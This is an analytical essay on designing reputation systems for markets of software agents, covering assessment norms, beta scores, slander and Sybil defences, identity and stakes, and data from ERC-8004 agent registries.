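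To apply either rule, the designer has to record the partner's reputation at the time of the decision as well as the action. If somebody later corrects A's record, B should not lose its standing for having refused A, since B acted on the record as it stood then. The record should also distinguish between declining a job and delivering worthless work. If a market ignores refusals, the chain of bad marks cannot start, even under image scoring, but agents can then turn away honest partners without harming their own reputation. Standing penalizes those refusals. I would keep the penalty small, since an agent may decline a job only because it is busy.

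### When observers disagree

The calculation above assumes public judgement, where everybody uses the same record. Under private judgement, each agent keeps its own opinions, and standing limits the damage less well. Suppose only B misreads A's work. B refuses A, and C, who thinks well of A, marks B as bad for turning away an honest partner. When C later refuses B, anyone who shares C's opinion of B approves. But D, who missed B's refusal, still thinks well of B and marks C as bad. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which a disagreement about one agent can damage the reputation of whoever refuses it, and observers who disagree about that agent may then disagree about the one who refused it.

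In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated groups of 50 players to test how much this matters. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as what the helper gave up. Each bystander had a 90 per cent chance of learning of an interaction and a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. Players could use one of the leading eight strategies, cooperate with everyone or defect against everyone, and they tended to copy whoever earned more.

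Standing was in use 0.5 per cent of the time and stern judging practically never, because defectors took over. Only a variant called consistent standing did well, and it was in use 89 per cent of the time. Under this rule, an agent in good standing must refuse to help a bad partner, but an agent in bad standing should help one. Even when this rule was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

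Part of the trouble was that defectors could earn good reputations by refusing to help one another. Under standing and stern judging, refusing a partner with a bad reputation is justified even when a defector does it. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional cooperators and defectors, the rule-followers thought well of 31 per cent of defectors under standing and 50 per cent under stern judging. A designer can close this loophole by using a rule that also considers the acting agent's own reputation, as consistent standing does.

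Stern judging was also one of the two rules that recovered worst from disagreements. Hilbe and colleagues started with a population in which everybody thought well of everybody else, except for one player who had a bad opinion of one other. Under these two rules, the population was least likely to return to universal good standing and took longest to do so. When errors continued, players who followed stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random.

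An equation in Murase and Hilbe's paper shows why. They consider the extreme case in which only one observer sees each interaction, so that opinions are statistically independent. Let h be the share of good opinions. Under standing, an observer thinks badly of an agent that refuses somebody the observer thinks well of, and two independent opinions clash in this way with probability h(1 − h). Allowing for errors,

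h = (1 − e)[1 − h(1 − h)] + e·h(1 − h).

With e at 5 per cent, h is 81 per cent. The same method gives these figures for a population in which everybody helps those they think well of:

| Rule | Good reputations with one shared record | Good opinions when each agent judges alone |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Standing | 95% | 81% |
| Stern judging | 95% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 5% |

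All of these agents are cooperators, so every bad mark is a mistake. With a shared record and standing, 5 per cent of them are in bad standing with everybody at any given time. With private judgement, each is refused in about one encounter out of five. The shared record does less damage overall, but it concentrates that damage on a few agents that cannot find another partner, so it needs a reliable way to correct mistakes.

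Private judgement also removes the incentive to be selective about whom to help. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. In their illustration, Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Her reputation with Charlie depends on his opinion of Bob, which she can't infer from her own, so she gains nothing by helping selectively and should treat everybody alike.

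In the task market with 5 per cent errors, each act of help under the standing norm makes Charlie about 73 percentage points more likely to think well of the helper. She gains 2.2 in later help and gives up 1, so she should help everyone, including defectors, who will then prosper. Under stern judging, half of all observers think badly of Bob, so helping him loses her as much approval as it gains, and she should help nobody.

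The remedy is to make opinions agree more often. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the probability that Charlie thinks well of Bob given that Alice does, and find that cooperation becomes easier to sustain as this probability rises. Agents can increase it by exchanging opinions, and a shared record raises it to one. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) cites earlier studies in which empathy, generosity and spatial structure helped for the same reason. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes rating reputations on a finer scale than good or bad, so that one misreading need not turn a good reputation bad.

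A designer should decide who will see the record before choosing a rule. Stern judging is a reasonable choice only if agents share a record and can trust it. If each agent forms its own opinions of the others, a more lenient rule is safer, and having agents exchange opinions will probably help more than refining the rule.

### From reports to a score

A common way to build a graded reputation is the beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online commerce:

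score = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2).

An agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. The formula assumes that each job has the same unknown probability of success, and that every value of that probability is equally likely before any reports arrive. The score is the expected value of that probability given the reports. An agent with no reports scores 0.5, though a market may choose a different starting value for newcomers.

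The added 1 and 2 prevent a single good report from producing a perfect score, but the score still hides how much evidence there is. These three agents look identical to a client that sees only the score:

| Good reports | Bad reports | Score | Chance that the true success rate is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 24% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 79 | 19 | 0.80 | 1% |

A client making a single deal in the task market needs only the score, because its expected payoff is 3p − 1 and uncertainty about p makes no difference on average. The amount of evidence matters if the client might hire the agent again or if others will learn from the result. An agent with one good and one bad report and an agent with ten of each both score 0.5. One more success would raise their scores to 0.60 and 0.52, and one more failure would lower them to 0.40 and 0.48. A trial of the agent with fewer reports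 is therefore much more informative, but a client that sees only the score can't tell which agent that is. The record should show the number of reports next to the score.

Jøsang and Ismail's system also allows for mixed results and changes in behaviour. A client that is half satisfied can submit half a good report and half a bad one. Reports on expensive jobs can carry more weight, so that an agent cannot build a reputation on trivial work and then cheat on something valuable. Whenever a new report arrives, the system multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, so older reports count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a report loses half its weight after about seven more arrive.

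This way of forgetting can prolong wrongful exclusion, because old reports fade only when new ones arrive. If nobody hires an agent because of its bad reports, it gets no new reports, and the bad ones keep their full weight indefinitely. Letting reports fade with time would avoid this, but a defector could then wait for its record to improve.

### False praise and slander

The beta score depends on honest reports. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before the sale went through.

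Slander does the most harm to agents with short records. Five false complaints lower an agent's score from 0.95 to 0.77 if it has 19 good reports, and from 0.75 to 0.33 if it has two. A competitor that wants to keep rivals out would therefore target them early. A system that records only praise is immune to slander, but its clients cannot tell an established defector from a newcomer.

One defence is to weight reports by the reporter's own reputation. Suppose a reporter has received R good and S bad reports, and has submitted r good and s bad reports about another agent. Jøsang and Ismail count its bad reports as

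2Rs / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R],

and its good reports in the same way, with r in place of s in the numerator. Ten complaints from a reporter with eight good reports and no bad ones count as four. From a reporter with one good report and seven bad ones, they count as 0.18, and from one with no record they count as nothing. This makes it less useful to create new identities for the purpose of submitting reports. Unfortunately, it also means that a defector can cheat honest newcomers without harm to its score, because their complaints have no weight.

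The method also assumes that an agent that does good work gives honest reports, and the eBay sellers show that this is unsafe. A better approach is to keep a separate score for honesty in reporting. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each agent keep a trust score for every neighbour and update it according to how well the neighbour's past reports match what the agent later observes. This works only if agents keep dealing with some of the partners that others have criticised, because if everyone avoids a slandered agent, nobody will find out that the reports were false.

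Verification is more reliable where the work can be tested. A registry can require each report to refer to a paid job and include the delivered work, so that a third party can repeat the test. Two colluding agents can still pay each other for easy jobs, but they must then do the work and pay the fees. The registry could limit its checks to a random sample of reports and any that would greatly change an agent's score. I would check complaints against agents with short records first.

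If false reports become common, agents may stop using the record. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) discusses two studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent those of others. As outside information became less reliable, players tended to ignore it. Agents that ignore the record must rely on their own experience, so a cooperator's good record does not help it with agents it has not met.

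### What learning agents make of a reputation

Even a sound rule is useful only if agents respond to it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, identified two coordination problems: agents have to agree on how to treat a partner with a given reputation and on which conduct earns that reputation. The labels "good" and "bad" mean nothing to them at first, and if everybody else ignores the labels and defects, an agent has no reason to do otherwise.

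To study how agents learn to treat partners, the experimenters imposed stern judging on ten learning agents that shared one record. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, evolutionary models predicted about 70 per cent cooperation, but the learning agents did hardly better under stern judging than under an ineffective rule. Even at a ratio of 10, they reached only about 40 per cent cooperation. Adding some agents with a fixed cooperative strategy helped, as did rewarding each agent for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. Together, the two measures stabilised cooperation even when the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations.

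Later work tried to have agents develop the rule themselves. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), each agent learns one policy for dealing with its four neighbours and another for rating them. The ratings affect learning because an agent counts its payoff in full if its reputation is perfect and at a discount if it is not. This stabilised cooperation, partly because cooperators formed clusters. Song and colleagues object that the method also discounts losses. With the even weighting they used for comparison, a cheated cooperator in the task market would register a loss of 1 if its reputation were perfect but only 0.5 if its reputation were zero, so the agents with the best reputations have the strongest incentive to stop cooperating.

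Their own method, COOPER, uses only the game's payoffs, and its agents learned a rule that a designer would probably not have chosen. Scores run from −1 to 1. When all ten agents could exchange opinions, cooperating with a partner lowered the partner's score by about 1, and defecting raised it by about 1. Agents cooperated with partners that scored above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore cooperate, which lowers both scores to about −1. In the next round they both defect, which returns the scores to about 0, and the cycle repeats. The score works rather like a balance of favours, in which an agent that has just received help is in debt.

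Helping reduced an agent's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5, so the two agents each averaged 0.1 per round, half of what they would have earned from steady cooperation. Song and colleagues argue that neither can gain by deviating. Their example supports this for an agent that defects once and then returns to the pattern, but under the same rules an agent that always defects does gain. It earns 0.5 in the first round, and its score falls to −1. Its partner defects in the second round, which restores the score to 0, so the agent can earn another 0.5 in the third, averaging 0.25 per round. An agent that always cooperates averages −0.05, because its partner defects against it every second round. The trained agents are more complicated than this two-agent sketch, but in the sketch the learned rule leaves consistent defectors better off than consistent cooperators.

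An operator who lets agents develop their own rule therefore needs to find out what the scores mean before showing them to anyone else. An outside agent that took a low score as a sign of defection would refuse partners only because someone had just helped them.

COOPER's cooperation rate also depended on the conditions. In a ten-agent network with a few well-connected hubs, it was 0.726 when agents reported their opinions truthfully and 0.47 when they could manipulate them. Changing every agent's initial score from 0 to 1 reduced the rate to 0.38. With 60 agents and the same amount of training, it was 0.336.

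### How far opinions should travel

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) kept the assessment rule fixed and varied how far opinions spread. Fifteen agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, divided at random into new groups of five each round, and averaged their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. An observer gave a good mark for cooperation, but gave a bad mark for defection only if it had cooperated itself, so two agents that defected against each other did not lower each other's reputation. This rule avoids one weakness of image scoring without requiring observers to know anyone's earlier reputation, although an agent that punishes a defector in front of a cooperator still gets a bad mark.

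Agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds regardless of how far opinions spread, and consistently defected without reputations. This is weaker evidence for the power of reputation than it seems, because Wu added each agent's reputation directly to its reward. Defecting earned 1 more than cooperating in any round, while the difference between the best and worst reputation was worth 2. The agents therefore had an incentive to maintain good reputations even if nobody treated them differently because of them. A designer cannot build that incentive into agents that belong to other people.

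The range of gossip made more difference in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back if an area is picked bare. Agents can also temporarily remove one another from play. Reputation more than doubled the average return. Both returns and inequality were highest when opinions reached the whole population. Wu suggests that a bad reputation then exposed an agent to repeated removal by everybody and was harder to recover from. When opinions spread only locally, the agents kept most of the gains without becoming less equal.

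Some of the agents with bad reputations had probably done nothing wrong. One rule in Harvest gave a bad mark to every agent in view whenever an observer could see no apples, so an agent that had held back would get the same mark as those that had stripped the area. Wider gossip spreads such mistakes as efficiently as accurate opinions. The case for sharing opinions widely is therefore strongest when the marks concern an agent's own conduct and somebody can check them.

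### Rules that treat groups differently

A rule may also work well for most of a market and badly for a minority. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 45 learning agents in a majority group and 5 in a minority. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Stern judging sustained high cooperation and fairness when it applied to everyone. When stern judging applied only within groups and image scoring applied between them, the agents could still learn to cooperate fairly, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation.

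Group sizes help explain how such an outcome can last. If partners meet at random, a majority agent has 44 potential partners in its own group and 5 outside it, while a minority agent has 4 inside and 45 outside. If cooperation between the groups breaks down, the majority agent loses about 10 per cent of its cooperative encounters and the minority agent loses 92 per cent. The majority has little reason to change its behaviour, and the market's average cooperation rate is still high. An operator should therefore compare payoffs between groups, such as agents that run on different models or come from different platforms.

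Stern judging did much better here than in the 2021 experiment, even though Anastassacos and colleagues had also tried a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. The learning methods differed: in Smit and Santos's model, an agent that received help treated it as a reward for its own last action towards a partner of the same kind, which probably made it easier to learn that helping brings help in return. Their agents also shared one set of reputations and made errors only 1 per cent of the time. If agents instead held private opinions, stern judging would leave reputations close to random, so its fairness in this experiment does not justify adopting it in a market without a shared record.

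## Tying a record to an agent that could start afresh

A bad record does little to deter an agent that can whitewash. Suppose the agents in the task market help every partner not known to be a defector. A defector that takes a new name after each interaction always looks like a newcomer, so it earns 3 every time, while the cooperators around it earn at most 2. Even a complete and accurate registry would not prevent this, because it would show no defections under the agent's current name.

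A Sybil attack also depends on names that are easy to create, but the attacker uses many of them at once to praise its main agent, slander its rivals or outvote honest reviewers. A market can deter whitewashing by treating newcomers worse, but this does little against false ratings from names that never do any business. The defence against those ratings is to limit how much a new name can change anyone's score.

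Both problems are older than software agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells newspaper reports of people who faked illness and hardship in online support groups. One woman moved to another group with new stories each time members found her out. In a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, a similar deception led many members to stop posting. The rest agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

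### How newcomers come to pay for other agents' cheating

Friedman and Resnick's model has a large population that plays in rounds. After each round, a share α of the agents leaves and an equal number of new ones arrives, so an agent stays for 1/α rounds on average. Agents meet in random pairs and play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. A public history shows what agents have done under each name and to whom. An agent can change its name without losing any payoff, and it then looks exactly like a new arrival.

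If names were permanent, newcomers would not have to accept any loss on entry. Agents could cooperate with newcomers and with everyone who followed the rules in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke them. A cheat would gain 1 immediately and lose 2 in the next round if it was still in the market, so cheating would bring no expected net gain as long as careers averaged at least two rounds.

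Once agents can change names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by taking a new name. Agents could instead punish everybody, by all defecting permanently after any defection. That sustains full cooperation until somebody defects by mistake. In a market of 1,000 agents that each defect by accident 1 per cent of the time, about ten will do so per round, and only one round in 23,000 will have no accidental defections. Forgiving everybody after a few rounds does not solve the problem, because the next mistake sets off the punishment again.

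Friedman and Resnick show that dues work better. Veterans, which are agents with a history under their current name, cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability d, which imposes the dues. A public random signal determines when veterans may defect, so observers can tell these defections from cheating. An agent that breaks the rules faces defection under its old name, and does best to take a new one and bear the dues again.

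The same reasoning gives the dues for the task market, where b = 3. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1. If it is still active in the next round, which has probability 1 − α, it comes back as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and loses 3d on average. With probability α it meets another newcomer, and misses the chance to collect dues worth d. Cheating just fails to pay when

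(1 − α) × d × [3(1 − α) + α] = 1.

With careers of ten rounds (α = 0.1), d is about 0.40. An honest newcomer earns 0.93 in its first round instead of 2, and a veteran earns 2.04 per round. The market as a whole does well, with an average payoff of 1.93.

In Friedman and Resnick's game, the dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2 − α), which is 5 per cent for careers of ten rounds. The loss per agent is roughly half a unit over its career, however long that is, so dues, like a hazing period, take the largest share of the payoff from agents that leave early.

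They can also shut out cooperators if they are higher than necessary. If veterans in the task market always defected against newcomers, a newcomer would lose 0.7 on average in its first round. An agent expecting to stay for ten rounds would still join, but one that wanted a single honest deal would stay away.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that the waste from charging agents that have done nothing wrong is almost unavoidable, though the charge seems unfair. Their theorem concerns equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It covers markets with free names, α below 0.3, a small error rate, and enough agents that many errors occur in every round. No equilibrium in such a market has an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α), which the dues already achieve.

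In the proof, a veteran must expect to earn enough more than a newcomer that it would rather keep its name than cheat and return under a new one. Creating this gap requires some defection, and a veteran's defection against a newcomer does it with the smallest total loss. It takes 2 from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, so it opens a gap of 3 with a total loss of 1. When two newcomers defect against each other, both lose 1 and nobody gains. Slow starts between newcomers are therefore less efficient than dues, and so is the mutual first-round defection that learning agents develop by themselves.

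The result depends on agents making mistakes. Without them, veterans could trust newcomers except after a defection, and since nobody would defect, newcomers would never face dues. A more flexible version would raise the dues after rounds with many defections. But where ten accidental defections are normal, an eleventh would barely raise the dues, so a cheat would add little to its own punishment. Agents in the model also lose their names by accident now and then. Otherwise counting would expose cheats. If ten agents left and eleven newcomers appeared, one of the newcomers must have been there before.

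A returning cheat and an honest newcomer look the same. If agents in the market could tell them apart, they would punish only the cheats and the agents that had defected by mistake, and the loss would shrink to about the error rate. Because they cannot, they must treat both alike, so any leniency toward newcomers also benefits returning cheats. The theorem applies when agents have only the public history to go on, so reducing the loss means making names harder to replace or finding other evidence about their holders. Ways to lower the dues for agents without a record belong with the rules for admitting them.

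### Charging for names, or issuing only one

An entry fee replaces the dues with a payment. In the task market with careers of ten rounds, a fee of 1.11 is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of still being there to pay it again. Veterans can then cooperate with newcomers from the first round. The fee wastes nothing if the market returns the money to its members, whereas a slow registration procedure uses up time that nobody gets back.

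Returning the money may lead agents to stay only to collect their share, and those that expect to leave soon will not recover what they paid. If the operator keeps the money, the fee shuts out agents with little to gain.

Differences in wealth make this worse. In Friedman and Resnick's example, careers last ten rounds and an agent earns 10 over its career. The fee reduces a poor agent's payoff by the full amount, but a wealthy agent's by only a hundredth of it. To deter the wealthy, the fee has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, which no poor agent would pay. A fee of 10 or less would keep poor agents in the market but wouldn't deter the wealthy from cheating. Designers of a market that admits both large companies and hobbyists face the same choice.

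Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, a name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one for a given market. Participants can still use replaceable names, but others will defect against anyone who does, so those who mean to cooperate choose the permanent kind. Newcomers with a permanent name can then be trusted at once, and the market returns to almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

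The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. The applicant creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private, and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number. It signs the request with the key of its real identity. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before and signs the disguised key without seeing the original. The applicant removes the disguise and has a valid certificate for the new key. It should wait a while before using the certificate, because an intermediary that sees a new name appear just after issuing a certificate could guess the owner.

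The operator still has to decide how much of an agent's activity one name should cover. A name that covers many marketplaces makes a bad record harder to escape and lets an agent that is new to one marketplace show its history from the others. But it also lets other people link activities that the owner may have good reasons to keep separate. The system also depends on real identities being hard to borrow, since someone who can apply in the names of ten friends can start afresh ten times.

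### How a good reputation can tempt its holder

In Friedman and Resnick's model, an agent always gains the same amount by cheating. In a real market, an agent with an excellent record gets larger jobs and so can steal more. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this. The volume of business that clients entrust to an agent, v(F, M), depends on the level F of its reputation and its maturity M, which both run from 0 to 1. The volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero. In the simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum volume.

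In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future reputation. If it cheats, it takes a share of the volume, pays a reset cost, and continues with a worse reputation or a new identity.

Suppose the agent can steal half of the volume, the fee is 0.1 per unit and the reset cost is 0.1. At a volume of 0.2, the agent could steal 0.1, but the reset would use up all of it, so the agent does better by earning its fee of 0.02. At the maximum volume of 1, theft brings in 0.4 after the reset cost, while honest work earns 0.1. An agent that considers only the current period does better by cheating once its volume exceeds 0.25.

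But an agent that steals would also lose its future fees. Let β be the weight it gives to next period's income relative to income now. An agent that expects to keep the maximum volume values its honest fees at 0.1/(1 − β). If β is 0.9, this comes to 1, twice the 0.5 it could steal. If β is 0.7, it comes to only 0.33. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever the share an agent can steal exceeds the fee divided by 1 − β. Otherwise, a better reputation makes the agent more careful. A good record can therefore discourage cheating by an agent with a steady stream of clients but encourage it in one whose owner is about to leave the business.

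A permanent name is a weak deterrent if one serious fraud counts as just another bad review. Suppose an agent has F and M both at 0.9, and the latest period counts for a tenth of each. If the agent cheats and keeps its name, a rating of zero lowers F to 0.81 while M stays at about 0.9, and under the volume formula from the simulations it loses only about 5 per cent of its business. If it has to restart with both values at 0.01, it loses 99 per cent. In the simulations, cheating was generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when cheats had to restart.

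### Setting a stake

A market can add a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it is found to have cheated. In this model the agent deposits a fraction s of the volume it handles. Keeping the money locked up costs an honest agent 5 per cent of the deposit per period, because it could have used the money elsewhere. At the maximum volume, cheating and honest work earn the same in the current period when

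0.5 − s − 0.1 = 0.1 − 0.05s, which gives s = 0.3/0.95 ≈ 0.32.

An agent with a larger stake than this has no immediate reason to cheat, whatever its reputation. Gatta and colleagues call this a myopic threshold because it ignores the future. In this example, an agent with β = 0.9 would stay honest without any stake, so it doesn't need the 32 per cent. But the myopic threshold is the right one for an agent that plans to shut down tomorrow.

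The threshold also leaves out the cost of good work. If honest work of acceptable quality costs 0.05 per period, the required stake rises to about 0.37. The model also assumes that a cheat always forfeits its deposit. If the market caught only half of all cheats, the stake in the original example would have to be about two thirds of the volume, even if every cheat still paid the reset cost.

The paper's numerical results show that a smaller stake can deter cheating when future earnings are taken into account. In one set of simulations, an agent could take 70 per cent of the volume, the fee was 0.06, the reset cost was 0.05, β was 0.9 and reputations changed very slowly. Without a stake, some agents with strong reputations gained by cheating. According to the formula for the limiting case in which reputations do not change, these were the agents with more than about 45 per cent of the maximum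 volume. A stake of 30 per cent removed the incentive to cheat, although the short-sighted formula would have required 61 per cent. These figures depend on chosen parameters, and nobody has yet estimated the share that real agents could steal or how patient their owners are.

The deposit also burdens honest agents. In the worked example, locking up 32 per cent of the volume costs an honest agent about 16 per cent of its fee. If a faulty test also confiscated the deposit in one honest period out of twenty, the agent would lose another 16 per cent or so of its fee, on average. An agent without capital could not take the job, however reliable it was.

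Gatta and colleagues also prove that a larger stake never increases the effort that agents who always stay honest put into their work, and can reduce it. Extra business is worth less when it requires a larger stake, so agents have less reason to do the high-quality work that attracts it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake or accepting assets with few other uses would reduce the burden.

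### What counts as the same agent

A once-in-a-lifetime identifier is possible for people because a person who changes names is still one person. It is less clear what a software agent's identifier should refer to, because an owner can run a thousand copies of a program, replace the model behind it overnight, or sell it.

ERC-8004 is the standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a token that the owner can transfer, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The token points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services, and the owner can later point it to a different file. Gatta and colleagues describe this as a protocol identity, which lasts but does not link the agent to somebody who bears the consequences of misconduct, as an economic identity would.

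If each copy of an agent has its own name, a fault that clients find in one doesn't affect the records of the others, and the owner can move its business to them. If all copies share a name, each good or bad report affects all of them, including copies with different instructions or tools. A shared name is reasonable for copies that do the same job with the same configuration. Many registered agents may well be near-copies. Xiong and colleagues had usable descriptions for roughly 99,000 agents, and the 50 most common texts covered 77 per cent of those agents.

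A change of model raises the opposite problem, because the name stays while the agent behind it changes. Wiping the record after every update would turn careful owners into newcomers several times a year and discourage them from fixing faults. Keeping the full record would let an owner build a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A market could keep the level of the reputation but reduce its maturity. With the beta score, for example, it could count each report from before the change as a tenth of a report. An agent with 79 good reports and 19 bad ones would then score 0.75 instead of 0.80, but two or three bad jobs would lower its score sharply.

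Letting agents sell their names has both drawbacks and benefits. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, less skilled sellers buy names from more skilled ones, so a good name still indicates skill, but less reliably. In the other, owners have a reason to keep their names clean even when they are about to leave, because they can sell them. An operator should at least show clients when a name last changed owners.

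Tying records to owners would deal with several of these problems. If each owner had one permanent identifier per market and registered all its agents under that identifier, it couldn't escape a bad record by copying an agent or switching to a new model. Honest agents would then suffer for the failures of other agents with the same owner, although the owner chose to run them all.

Treating the wallet that registered an agent as its owner is far less fair. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for others, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. A contract belonging to another platform, Olas, held 605 identities for separate services. A rule that punished every agent registered by the same wallet could exclude thousands of unrelated agents because one agent cheated.

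### What the first public registries contain

ERC-8004 has two more registries. Any address can rate an agent in the Reputation Registry, except those belonging to the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with optional labels for what it measures, and the reviewer can attach evidence of payment. Anyone consulting the registry chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and can then request the average. The registry does not calculate an official score.

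The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the task with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, so their data come from the other two registries.

They examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in early 2026. To find possible Sybil attacks, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. The flagged reviewers made up 74 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 per cent on Base. The table combines their counts.

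| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| With any rating | 4.8% | 4.8% | 56% |
| With a rating from an unflagged reviewer | 4.1% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Even the second row may overstate how many agents clients can reach, because it counts every agent that lists at least one contact address, and a listed address need not respond. On Base, more than 70 per cent of the rated agents had no valid file with a declared service, so most ratings there can hardly have come from satisfied customers.

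Unrelated customers of one exchange may receive their first funds from the same wallet, and a company may have honest reasons to run several reviewers, so shared funding doesn't prove fraud. But the flagged groups also behaved suspiciously. In the largest ones, reviewers worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same few scores with the same labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers had written all 29,444 ratings.

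On each chain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 payments in the stablecoin USDC require. Only 6.2 per cent of them had.

The ratings are hard to compare because some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, while some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry also accepts almost any value, so one extreme rating can distort a simple average. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

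Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, scores based on the median or a trimmed average, ratings tied to real payments, and a limit on the influence of reviewers with the same source of funds. A median would prevent a single extreme rating from determining the score, but three false ratings are enough to control the median of an agent with two honest ones, and rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average. Clients that can check an agent's work directly should give these ratings little weight for now.

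Another count also found that few agents have any history. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, posted on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David found that 95 per cent of 34,338 agents on Ethereum had no clients by 9 June 2026. The 4.8 per cent with at least one client matches the share with a rating in the table. "Client" probably means an address that left feedback, in which case an agent whose paying customers never rated it would count as having no clients.

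On Ethereum, 53 per cent of registered agents had never had a registration file, and owners had registered 48 per cent in batches of up to 182. Reserving a name for later use is legitimate, but a reserved name cannot do a job, so ignoring it does not exclude a cooperator. Of the roughly 30,800 agents on Ethereum without a rating, fewer than 1,200 can have had a valid file with a declared service, so these figures should not be read as tens of thousands of newcomers that nobody would hire. Some of the agents with a valid file and a declared service may have been looking for work and failed to find it because they had no record. The registries can't show how many, since they record neither clients' searches nor the agents that clients turn down.

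## Shutting out untrustworthy agents

Once agents cannot easily shed their records, a market's designers have to decide what consequences a bad record should have. These can range from one client refusing to deal with the agent to the agent losing a deposit.

| Means | Who decides | Who pays, besides the excluded agent | Evidence it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One client | The client, if the deal would have gone well | A reasonable doubt | The client accepts next time |
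| Cut links | Each neighbour | Neighbours that lose a good partner | A bad dealing or a credible report | Somebody offers a new link |
| Smaller or supervised tasks | A client or the operator | Whoever checks the work | A weak or mixed record | Good results on the restricted work |
| Score floor | The operator, for everyone at once | Clients that would have hired the agent | A score based on enough reports | A higher score or a correction |
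| Collective expulsion | A vote or a panel | All members, who lose the agent's future work | Evidence that the voters can examine | An appeal or a fixed term |
| Forfeited stake | A judge or an automatic test | Honest agents that must also lock up deposits | Proof of a particular breach | A refund, if somebody still holds the money |

A client needs little evidence to refuse an agent because the client itself bears much of the loss if the refusal is wrong. It can reverse the decision the next time they meet, and the refused agent can try elsewhere.

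In a network where agents deal only with their neighbours, cutting a link is a lasting refusal to deal with that neighbour. If an agent has 30 neighbours and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it, it loses one or two links on average when they judge independently, but has a 5 per cent chance of losing all 30 when they copy one another. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, cite a finding that cooperative clusters can leave their least connected members worse off than if cooperation had collapsed. They add that the finding did not account for members regaining partners by improving their reputations.

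Smaller tasks limit the damage while clients in the market continue to learn about the agent. If a job is a tenth of the usual size, a cheated client in the task market loses 0.1 instead of 1. The operator should raise the limit gradually, because a patient defector may behave well until the jobs are large enough to be worth cheating on.

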